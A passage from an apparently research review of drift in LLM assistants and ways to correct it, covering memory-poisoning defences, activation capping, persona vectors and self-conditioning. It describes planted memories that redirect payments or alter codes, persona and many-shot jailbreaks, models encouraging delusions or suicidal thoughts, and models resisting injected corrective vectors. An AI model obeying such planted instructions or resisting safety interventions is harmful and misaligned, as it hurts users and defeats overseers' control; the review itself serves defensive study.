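Removing the detector trained on successful runs cut the full system's overall success rate from 69% to 46%. In banking, the success rate fell to 28%, barely above the 27% for plain retries, even though the agent still received guidance and live checks. Removing Repair Memory instead cut the overall rate to 52%. Both reduced versions did worse than the version with complete guidance but no live checks, which reached 60%, so live checks can't make up for a poor diagnosis.

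The size of the first drop is puzzling because the system wasn't very precise at locating errors. The step it judged most likely to be the cause was typically 5.5 steps away from the first visible violation, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule that looks near the end of the run. Either the details of the diagnosis matter a great deal, or chance affected these results more than the table suggests.

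The live checks also caused some tasks to fail. In banking, they rescued 13 tasks that guidance alone had not, but lost 3 that guidance alone had rescued, a net gain unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021). The system intervened an average of 11 times per rescued task and 29 times per lost task. In the lost tasks, repeated warnings about a necessary action could lead the agent to keep revising its plan instead of acting. This is a form of overcorrection, though difficult tasks may also trigger more warnings.

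These results would be harder to get outside a benchmark, because the benchmark's evaluator determines which attempts failed. Without one, someone would have to notice the failure, such as a cheque that never arrived, and a second attempt might start from records that the first had already changed.

#### Examples from before the drift

The system could also store the agent's good behaviour and show it to the agent later. *Agent Drift* proposes two methods of this kind. *Memory consolidation* periodically condenses an agent's history, keeping what is useful and dropping what is out of date. *Behavioural anchoring* gives the agent examples of how it behaved before it drifted. For the tutor, these could be its replies to the first four exercises.

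The paper's estimated gains come from simulations and theoretical analysis, not from observations of working agents. Behavioural anchoring is still plausible, because Robinette and colleagues found that smaller models followed a rule after reading a history of replies that obeyed it. If the history already contains drifted behaviour, memory consolidation may summarise it as an established habit, a risk that anchoring largely avoids.

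### Correcting the answer while the model writes it

In *Answer Engineering*, Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) change the model's text at the point where it goes wrong, instead of relying on guidance at the start of the task to influence everything that follows. Experts write rules for a procedure, and software checks the model's reasoning against them as the model writes. If a step breaks a rule, the software replaces it, has the model rewrite it, or inserts the required words. The model then continues from the edited text.

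In symbols, $r_i$ is the model's original *i*-th step and $r_i^*$ is the version the software accepts. The final answer $y$ comes from

$$y \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid s, r_1^*, \dots, r_n^*),$$

where $s$ is the description of the case and $P_\theta$ is the unchanged model. If the tutor starts to write "so x equals", the software could delete those words and insert "What could you add to both sides?" The student would never see the slip, and it wouldn't remain in the context as an example for later replies.

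The test was about diagnosing sudden sensorineural hearing loss. The researchers used templates to generate pairs of cases, one of this condition and one of a contrasting condition, and measured how often the model's answers complied with the diagnostic protocol.

| Method | Sudden hearing loss | Contrasting condition | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.5% | 1.6% | 28.1% |
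| Step-by-step reasoning | 25.1% | 58.9% | 42.0% |
| Edits during the answer | 83.5% | 77.9% | 80.7% |

The edits improved both diagnoses, while asking the model to reason step by step improved one and made the other worse. But the rules and the score come from the same protocol, so some improvement from the edits was almost guaranteed. Behaviour-specific instruction had a similar problem, because the monitor had access to the judges' questionnaire. The problem is less serious here if the only aim is to follow the protocol, as it might be in a hospital.

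This method suits procedures that experts can write down in advance. Editing rules for patience or for a student's inattention would be much harder to write. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia claim only partial protection against omitted steps. The operator also needs software that can interrupt the model mid-answer and change what it has written. We can't tell from answers to separate template cases whether the edits would keep working through a long conversation.

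### When memories cause the drift

Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to the context of later conversations to personalise their answers, whether or not the facts are relevant to the task. In an example from *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, a user likes to skim novels. When the user later asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, the agent chooses "quick" validation instead of "comprehensive".

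The benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five personality traits and seven professional fields. An agent makes the same tool call with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that express a trait such as impatience or thrift. Each scenario has a set of critical settings, $P^*$. If $D$ is the set of those that change from their no-memory value to a worse one, the *degradation rate* is

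$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P^*|}.$$

A rate of 0.5 means half the critical settings got worse. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with the other memories.

The researchers designed this as a worst case. A language model revised each scenario over several attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary memories cause drift. When the researchers used memories written for a different scenario, with no important words in common with the request, the excess drift over neutral memories fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 in GPT-5.4. More than half of the excess in GPT-5.4 depended on memories tailored to the task, but a substantial effect remained.

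The drift also persisted when three widely used memory programs controlled what was stored and retrieved. These programs often stored memories without their personal context, so a habit of skimming novels could become a general preference for speed. They also tended to retrieve memories that only superficially resembled the request, much as the tutor's search found the rule about finished tests.

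#### A user's profile and the model's reasoning

Memories can change how a model reasons even when they are irrelevant to the question. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) chose 422 questions on matters such as work disputes and ethical dilemmas, where no answer is objectively correct and the asker's identity shouldn't matter. They put a fact about the user, such as age, occupation or disability, before each question. A language model then labelled each reasoning step with the kind of value that step appealed to.

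Suppose the steps in a model's reasoning are labeled protective, protective, practical without the memory, and personal, social, practical with it. Two of the three aligned steps differ, so the drift score is 2/3. The score aligns sequences of different lengths before counting mismatches, so an extra step of the same kind doesn't necessarily count as drift.

All ten kinds of personal fact changed the reasoning in all four models, by roughly 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations above the variation without added text. Meaningless filler had no significant effect in the two models used to validate the score. Facts about disability and transgender status were usually among the three that caused the most drift.

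A high score means that the reasoning changed, which isn't always for the worse, since people can reasonably approach a dispute at work in more than one way. Fang and colleagues report that the final answers often remained plausible, although human raters found them less helpful. The change is a concern mainly because nothing in the questions justified treating users differently. To reduce the effect, the researchers retrained models instead of changing the added text.

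Both this test and the one with tool settings used single requests, so the memories altered the first answer. The tests show that added text can move a model away from its intended behavior, but not whether the effect grows over a conversation. Since even the agent's early replies are affected, a monitor would need to compare them with replies from an agent that hadn't received the memories.

### Rewriting a harmful memory

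*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with memories that an attacker has planted. In one example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains the attacker's payment address. To find the harmful one, the system has to predict what the agent would do differently without it.

To collect training data, the researchers stop an agent just before an action and let it finish the task twice from the same point. One run uses the original memory, and the other uses a version with any harmful instructions removed. They record whether the change altered the next action, prevented an attack, prevented a rule violation or saved the task from failure. They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result for each of these four outcomes. They then train a small language model to predict the outcomes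 from what the agent has read before it acts.

This model gives each retrieved memory four probabilities. If the highest, the memory's risk score, reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it, removing the harmful instructions and keeping the useful facts. In one test, the agent needed a stored transaction code, but three of its four retrieved memories contained a planted instruction to change the code's last character. Their risk scores were 0.41, 0.33 and 0.20, all above the threshold of 0.033. After GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote them, the agent used the correct code and completed the task.

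Rewriting also does less damage than deletion when the detector flags a harmless memory. On one benchmark, about 4% of the memories caused drift when the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. At a setting that flagged 10% of harmless memories, the detector caught 55% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 memories, it would flag about 96 harmless ones and 23 of the 41 harmful ones, so about one flagged memory in five would be harmful. Deletion would lose all 96 harmless memories, but a careful rewrite could keep most of their content.

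When Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until the system rewrote nearly every memory, the agents' task success collapsed. At the chosen thresholds, the system added an average of 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, and rewriting caused about 80% of the delay.

### Removing text or adding more

The transaction test is part of the Mem2ActBench benchmark. The table shows results on this benchmark for one type of attack, in which planted memories stay inactive until a particular topic comes up. Lower attack success and higher task success are better.

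| Defence | Treatment of suspect memories | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 77.4% | 11.5% |
| SMSR | Leaves them out | 52.7% | 24.3% |
| Language model as auditor | Rewrites them | 13.9% | 39.5% |
| A-MemGuard | Adds lessons from earlier failures | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| DriftGuard | Rewrites them | 3.3% | 56.1% |

Here, adding lessons did better than leaving memories out, and rewriting gave both the best result and a middling one. But the defences also differ in how they decide which memories are suspect. The auditor and DriftGuard rewrite memories in the same way, yet their task success differs by 17 percentage points. The gap between SMSR and A-MemGuard is 18 points, so better detection alone could explain why adding lessons did better than leaving memories out.

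The benefits also varied between benchmarks. On STATE-Bench, DriftGuard only raised task success under the same attack from 45.7% to 54.0%. These comparisons don't include agents with clean memories, so it is unclear how close any defence came to full recovery.

In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, removing harmful memories looks more effective than instructing the model to ignore them. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 it had with neutral memories. A filter removed every harmful memory before the agent could read it, which should leave the agent nearly where it would be with no memories.

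But the filter had an easy task, because none of the benchmark's personal memories were relevant to the professional requests. The researchers also tried it on 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories. It kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of the harder cases, the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his arguments about animals. That memory is relevant to planning meals because it suggests that the user is vegetarian, but it doesn't mention food.

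The better approach also depends on why the agent went wrong. If an agent sets validation to "quick" because of an irrelevant memory about novels, removing the memory addresses the cause. Deleting a memory would not have helped the banking agent that left out the cheque amount, because it needed to be told what was missing.

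## Can the correction be made inside the model instead of in its text?

Reminders, retrieved notes and rewritten memories all have to compete with the rest of the context. An operator with access to a model's internal values can change those instead of the text. Split-softmax changes the attention weights, while vector injection changes the embeddings or activations at one of three places.

| Method | What the operator does | Access needed | Tests against drift |
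|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | Puts extra vectors before the first token | Input embeddings, and the ability to train through the model | No direct test |
| Role embeddings | Adds a vector to every token to show who wrote it | Input embeddings or layers, plus some retraining | Only jailbreaks that imitate a long conversation |
| Activation steering | Adds a direction to the activations | The chosen layers, at every token | A few replayed conversations |

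### A prefix without words

A *learned prefix*, also called a soft prompt, consists of vectors $m_1, \dots, m_K$ placed before the conversation $x$. To find them, developers collect replies $y$ that show the desired behaviour, such as a tutor's questions that don't reveal the solution. They then adjust the vectors, but not the model's weights, to minimise

$$-\sum \log P_\theta(y \mid m_1, \dots, m_K, x),$$

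which falls as the desired replies become more probable. The vectors don't have to match the embedding of any word, so the school couldn't read its own instruction or check it for mistakes.

A prefix, like the system prompt, can get a smaller share of the attention as the conversation grows. The software could insert the vectors again later, but nobody seems to have published a test of this on a drifted conversation. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports a test of "resistance to drift" in which its own method beats a baseline called "Prefix + SBERT". But the extra turns in that test refine the persona, and accuracy rises with them, so the result is little evidence of how either method handles turns that pull a model away from its persona.

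### Marking who wrote each token

In *role embeddings*, "role" means the speaker, not the character a model is told to play. Normally, markers at the start of a message show who wrote it. Role embeddings repeat that information at every token by adding one vector to the user's tokens and another to the model's.

The vectors are meant to stop *many-shot jailbreaks*, in which a user pastes in a long fake dialogue where an assistant keeps answering harmful questions, and the model continues the pattern. In early experiments on Llama 3, adding them reduced the effect of each extra fake example but also made the proper response less likely, until researchers trained the model further on about 2,000 examples.

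Drift may be harder to correct this way than a fake dialogue, which comes from the user and which role embeddings would mark as the user's. The tutor wrote the half-solved exercises in its context, so role embeddings would correctly label them as its own and might make it more likely to follow them as examples. Role embeddings could be more useful when a model picks up the other speaker's behaviour, as Li and colleagues' French-speaking agent did when it became joyful.

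### Finding the Assistant's direction

Most of the evidence on vector injection concerns the third place, the activations. *The Assistant Axis* looked for the direction that separates a model's default character from the other characters it can play. It used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles ranging from editor and consultant to ghost.

For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the 1,200 answers by how fully the model had taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the answers in each category to get a *role vector* $r_i$. They also averaged the activations over 1,200 answers the model gave as itself, to get a default vector $d$. At each layer, the axis is the default minus the mean of the $n$ role vectors from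 fully played roles:

$$v = d - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i.$$

Subtracting one average from another always produces a direction, whether or not that direction is meaningful in the model. As a check, the researchers ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, on the role vectors alone. The main direction ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to ones such as the evaluator and the consultant. When they placed the default vector on this scale, it was 3% of the range away from the consultant's end. The axis and this main direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at each model's middle layer.

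Pushing the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it had been born in São Paulo. When they pushed harder, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, theatrical prose.

One direction can't describe everything about a character. An angel and a demon lie at similar distances from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening exchanges with Qwen, each followed by 440 harmful questions, the paper found only moderate correlations, from 0.39 to 0.52, between position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers. Position therefore accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

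### Conversations that move a model along the axis

The researchers next had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test had no system prompt, so any drift was away from their default character. The tested models mostly stayed near the Assistant's end when helping with code or editing text. With all three simulated users, they moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

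The user's latest message mattered most. An embedding of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own nature and requests for a particular literary voice produced low positions, while technical questions and well-defined tasks produced high ones.

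The history still matters, because a user's fifteenth message depends on the previous fourteen. But this finding suggests that an ordinary request can sometimes reverse the drift. In one example, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, and Qwen's position returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

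The tutor's drift would probably not show up on this axis, because "Just give me the answer" is a well-defined task, the kind of message that keeps a model near the Assistant. A monitor that measured only this axis could fail to detect the drift even if the tutor were solving every exercise.

### Activation capping

If an activation falls too far from the Assistant's end, *activation capping* raises it to a minimum. Let $h$ be a token's activation at one layer, $v$ the axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v \rangle$ the *projection*, or the position of $h$ along the axis. With a threshold $\tau$, the rule is

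$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0).$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $\tau = 5$. A token with $h = (3, 1)$ has a projection of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, which is 2.4 below the threshold. The rule adds 2.4 times the axis:

$$(3, 1) + 2.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.44, 2.92).$$

The new projection is exactly 5. A token with $h = (5, 5)$ has a projection of 7, so the minimum in the formula is 0 and the token doesn't change. Constant steering that added 2.4 to every token would also push this one, from 7 to 9.4. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, says the reason for capping is that constant steering risks damaging a model's abilities.

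The researchers had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. Capping adds no text to the context, and each capped layer needs only a short calculation per token.

The capping threshold is the 25th percentile of projections in a large sample of default and role-played answers, which is close to the default Assistant's average projection. If the Assistant's projections are spread evenly around that average, capping alters about half of them, though many only slightly. That is broader than Anthropic's description suggests, since it says capping acts only when activations leave their normal range.

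#### Half of the harmful answers remain

The main test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, in which the system prompt gives the model a persona likely to help with a harmful request. Across the three models, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without the persona.

Accounts of how much capping helped differ. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news article about the research, gives these rates of harmful answers:

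| Model | Without capping | With capping | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

These figures match the "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's summary. The paper's text gives "nearly 60%", which would leave about 33% for Qwen and 26% for Llama. Even with that larger reduction, the capped models were far more dangerous than without the jailbreak. By the article's figures, capping removed only about half of the harm the personas added.

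The models showed no overall loss of ability on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. According to the article, Qwen's mathematics score rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's emotional intelligence score rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. These may not be real improvements, because running the same models with different software changed scores by 2 to 3%. The researchers also chose their settings by comparing many combinations of layers and thresholds, apparently on the same tests, so results on new tests might be slightly worse.

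#### Prevention in replayed conversations

The jailbreaks set the persona in one step, so they don't test whether capping corrects gradual drift. The paper's evidence for that comes from a few long conversations. In one, Qwen was at first cautious about whether it was conscious, but under pressure it began to encourage a user's delusions about awakening it. In two others, models supported users as they withdrew from everyone else, and one model encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the users' messages with capping switched on, the models stayed more cautious and suggested contact with other people, and Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress.

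These are selected cases, and a real user might have written something else after a better reply. The cap was also active throughout each replay, so the model never built up the same history of drifted answers. The cases support capping for preventing drift, but they don't show that it can correct a conversation that has already drifted by turn 15.

To test whether capping can rescue a drifted model, researchers would have to switch it on only after the drift. Adding a direction to the activations raises the projection along that direction almost automatically, so a recovered projection is weak evidence of a successful correction. Anyone who steers along an axis therefore needs another measure of success, preferably a score of the replies themselves. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses a similar axis only for measurement, accounts for this effect. It estimates how far an injected direction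 would move the activations along the axis just because the two partly align, and subtracts that amount.

*The Assistant Axis* found that coding kept models near the Assistant persona, whereas *ContextEcho* found drift in long coding sessions. Length may explain the difference, because the conversations in *The Assistant Axis* lasted fifteen turns and those in *ContextEcho* lasted more than a thousand.

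### An English threshold in other languages

A school in Kenya might run the same tutor in Swahili. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations and no human checked them, which could matter more in languages with less training data.

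The capping threshold calibrated in English transferred badly to the 30 other languages, because the model's average default activation was already below it in every one. An English cap would therefore correct a normal Swahili conversation as if it had drifted, pushing it towards the English Assistant. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how this would affect the answers.

The English direction transferred to other languages better than the similarities suggest. The researchers tested 315 requests in each of nine languages, combined with a jailbreak that tells the model to play a harmful character. Steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis did slightly better than the English one, but the difference was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. An operator could probably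 reuse the English direction and recalibrate the threshold, although nobody has tested that combination.

### Persona vectors for other characters

Capping helps only if the Assistant is the character the operator wants. Anthropic reports that steering towards the Assistant makes models resist role-play, so it would probably make Leins and colleagues' simulated students with ADHD fall out of character faster. Capping is less likely to disrupt the tutor, since "tutor" is one of the roles closest to the Assistant in Llama. But it can't be expected to restore the tutor's rule against giving answers. A default Assistant solves 5x − 4 = 31 when a student asks, and pushing the tutor further towards the Assistant could make it even more willing to do so.

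A *persona vector* targets one trait instead. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), using traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) follows their procedure with styles of reasoning. One system prompt encourages a trait, for example "Respond like a strategic planner", and another discourages it, for example "Do not plan or outline". If $Y^+$ and $Y^-$ are the two sets of answers and $\bar a_l$ is the average activation at layer $l$, the vector is

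$$v_l = \bar a_l(Y^+) - \bar a_l(Y^-).$$

To steer the model, the software adds a multiple of this vector as the model writes each token $t$:

$$\tilde a_l(t) = a_l(t) + \alpha v_l.$$

For the tutor, one prompt would call for withholding the solution and the other for giving it. A negative $\alpha$ suppresses a trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which adding a persona vector made a model behave badly and subtracting it suppressed that behaviour. It also argues that steering should fail if applied too late in the model's processing, after the model has committed to a course of action.

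#### The cost of steering during use

A larger $\alpha$ strengthens the trait but can also make the answer worse. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) chose the strength for each trait so that a 7-billion-parameter model's text remained coherent, and used a judge to score both coherence and the trait. Scoring coherence is a sensible precaution, because a tutor too incoherent to reveal the answer would still score perfectly on a rule against revealing it.

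Steering can have side effects even when the text stays coherent. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* describes a case where steering a reasoning model towards an "arbiter" persona made it stop reasoning once it had committed to a solution. A vector for decisiveness could similarly make a tutor stop checking a student's work too early.

*PERSONA* (2026) predicts a suitable steering strength for each situation to avoid unnecessary steering. Its adaptive method preserved or slightly improved scores on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, in three model families. But the predicted strengths on MMLU were close to zero, so the result shows that the method can avoid steering when it isn't needed but provides little evidence of how steering affects performance when it is active. The tutor needs its correction in the middle of a maths problem, where a loss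 of accuracy would do the most harm.

### Models that restart a steered answer

A model may also resist an injected vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100 and the second scored 75, although the vector was still active and the second explanation included an unrelated law of optics.

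The researchers adjusted each vector's strength until first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. A judge model then counted explicit restarts and checked whether the last attempt was better than the first.

| Model | Answers with a restart | Answers with a restart that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |

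Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The instruction in the second row told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed itself going off-topic. With this instruction, restarts were about four times as common, but the share that improved the answer stayed at roughly half. The comparison between models can't separate the effects of size, design and training.

#### The off-topic text sets off the restart

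These restarts could happen because the model detects the change to its activations or because it reads its own off-topic text. To separate the two explanations, the researchers gave an unsteered Llama 3.3 70B the off-topic opening of an answer and let it continue. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and succeeded in about 95% of those cases. The steered model in the same comparison restarted 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases. So the text alone can cause a restart, and the vector seems to hinder recovery. One passage in the paper says that a deviation in the activations triggers the correction, which is hard to reconcile with this test.

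It is less clear what keeps the model on topic after the restart. The new text itself could, since on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. But when McKenzie and colleagues supplied an on-topic passage of the same length under the same steering, it helped less than half as much as the model's own corrected text. They also found 26 internal features associated with self-correction, and switching these off reduced restarts by 25%. Some of the resistance to steering may therefore come from inside the model.

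#### Would a model resist a corrective vector?

McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model can't distinguish a harmful vector from a helpful one, so it might also resist a safety intervention. The risk is probably lower for a well-made correction than their experiment suggests, because they used vectors that ruined the answer. A corrective vector should produce a reply that fits the question, with nothing obvious to retract. The researchers also excluded abstract vectors, such as one for politely rejecting a user's request, because models have difficulty recognising their effects as abnormal. The school would inject a vector close to that example.

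A long conversation that has already drifted could change this. If the tutor has solved the last five exercises, the model may treat a sudden question about the sixth as the mistake. It might then apologise and supply the answer, just as Llama went back to probability. No experiment has tested this. The model could also resist the correction without saying so, and a count of explicit restarts would miss that.

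The instruction's effect matters to operators who combine reminders with vectors, because a reminder to return to the task resembles the instruction that made restarts four times as common. If the reminder and the vector have the same aim, combining them should do no harm and might even limit the damage from a badly calibrated vector. If they conflict, as when a reminder describes a student with ADHD and a cap pushes towards the Assistant, the reminder could help the model overcome the vector.

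Detecting an injected vector doesn't by itself enable a model to resist it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to report when a concept had been injected into their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of injected concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms. But on a set of factual questions, the trained models followed injected vectors 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training. They also complied with more harmful requests when no vector was present, so an operator who wants a model to report tampering may have to accept weaker safeguards.

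## Can a model recover while its drifted answers stay in the context?

Neither a corrective vector nor a reminder changes the earlier messages in a conversation. If the school's software restates the rule before exercise eleven, the context still contains the half-solved fifth exercise and the full solutions to the eighth, ninth and tenth. That one message has to outweigh four examples of the behaviour it forbids. Models pick up patterns from examples in their context, an ability called *in-context learning*. Developers use it when they show a model a few finished tasks before a new one, but a model can also learn from its own bad replies in the same way.

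To find out how much the old replies matter, one can give a model the same request with and without them.

### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, came close to this comparison. They split each of 600 instructions, for six kinds of task such as writing code and solving maths problems, into pieces that a simulated user revealed at most one per message. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

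On average, 15 models did 39% worse when an instruction came in pieces over several messages than when it came whole. The splitting itself did little harm, since the models kept 95% of their original performance when all the pieces came as a list in one message. The gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction also more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100.

One cause was that models guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours, and it has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one, five hours.

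This differs from the tutor's drift because the model didn't have the whole task at the start. The loss disappeared when the task was to translate a document two sentences at a time, because the model could finish each part separately, and the tutor's exercises are separate too. The experiment is still useful here because it tested two ways to recover. In *recap*, a final user message restates all the pieces. In *snowball*, every message repeats all the earlier pieces. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

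| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |

Recap recovered 44% of the loss in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one. Snowball recovered 31% and 18%, although it repeated the information far more often. But Recap is less realistic, because software can't predict which message in a conversation with a real user will be the last.

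The final recap message contains the same information as the single message in the second row, so the remaining differences of 18 and 14 points must come from what preceded the recap, including the model's own answers.

The true gap between recap and a single fresh message is probably wider. If conversations stopped as soon as the model was right, recap was tried only on the failures. For GPT-4o mini, 49.6% of conversations failed, and recap fixed 16.1 percentage points of these, or 32%. A single fresh message succeeded 84.4% of the time, so it must have solved at least 84.4 − 50.4 = 34.0 points of the same failures, or 69%. For GPT-4o, the figures are 43% for recap and at least 78% for a fresh message.

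### Newer models lose less, for mixed reasons

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) repeated the experiment with 750 factual questions and ten models. In most of the tests, the software searched a collection of documents before each reply. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct answer. When the search used all the user's messages so far, splitting the questions lowered the average score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, though its results varied almost twice as much from run to run.

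The conversation may not explain the 11.7%. On average across the seven search methods, putting the pieces into one message lowered the score by 5.8 points compared with the original question, and spreading them over several messages raised it by 0.6. The rewording made the searches worse, and the extra searches in a conversation then found some of the missing documents. Without any search, the rewording lowered the score by 2.5 points from 23.0, and the conversation lowered it by another 1.5. The conversation may do more harm than this, because each one was scored on the best of its several answers.

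Recap and snowball restored the full score with search methods that first extract names or keywords from the query, but only part of it with the other methods. The repeated text also went into the search, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had stopped relying on their earlier answers.

Accuracy falls further when users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports relative drops of up to about 30% from single-message accuracy. On software tasks, GPT-5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed 542 coding tasks through eight requests each. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. Those turns asked for other changes, so this is evidence that models seldom repair old damage unprompted,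 but it doesn't show what happens when a user points the damage out.

### Wrong answers planted in the history

In these conversations, each model produced its own history, so a hard problem could have caused both the early mistakes and the late ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues ruled out this explanation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) by writing the history themselves. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. Each user message contained a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total is 88 after "alarm" and 57 after "coach".

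The researchers replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and checked the model's reply at turn 100. A reply counted as correct if it changed the previous total by the right amount, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make a later reply wrong.

The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the hundredth reply was. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Accuracy also fell somewhat after an error-free history, a drop they attribute to its length. Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer, and the largest, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even they became less accurate as the share of errors grew.

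The effect matters because small losses of accuracy add up over a long task. If a model gets each reply right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it has an even chance of completing

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

replies without a mistake. For *p* = 0.99, that is about 69. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on its first reply, but by the fifteenth turn it was more likely than not to have made a mistake.

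#### Reasoning before the answer

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Asking Gemma 3 to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may direct a model towards succeeding at the task rather than continuing the text. The software also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the model to start afresh.

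Laban and Hayashi found no such benefit. The two reasoning models in their experiment, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. But the bad material in the two histories was different. A wrong total is only a number, whereas a premature solution contains guesses about what the user wants, which a model can mistake for the user's own requirements. The reasoning models' answers were also 33% longer, which left more room for such guesses.

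The tutor's history is different again, because its bad replies repeat a habit but contain correct algebra and no false information. A tutor that reasoned from its rule before each reply might be able to ignore the habit, as Qwen3 ignored the wrong totals, but neither experiment tested a model in a role.

*Same Evidence, Different Answers* describes a planted error that is harder to ignore. After the user gives the complete problem, the software inserts an assistant message that claims to have checked the calculation and states a wrong result as final. The user then asks only for the answer. The model has everything it needs to solve the problem again, but the context also contains a wrong answer that appears to be its own.

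#### Asking the model to check itself

Telling a model to look for its mistakes may not stop it from copying them. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total before each new step. Gemma 3 became more accurate in the early turns, but the checking filled its context sooner and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

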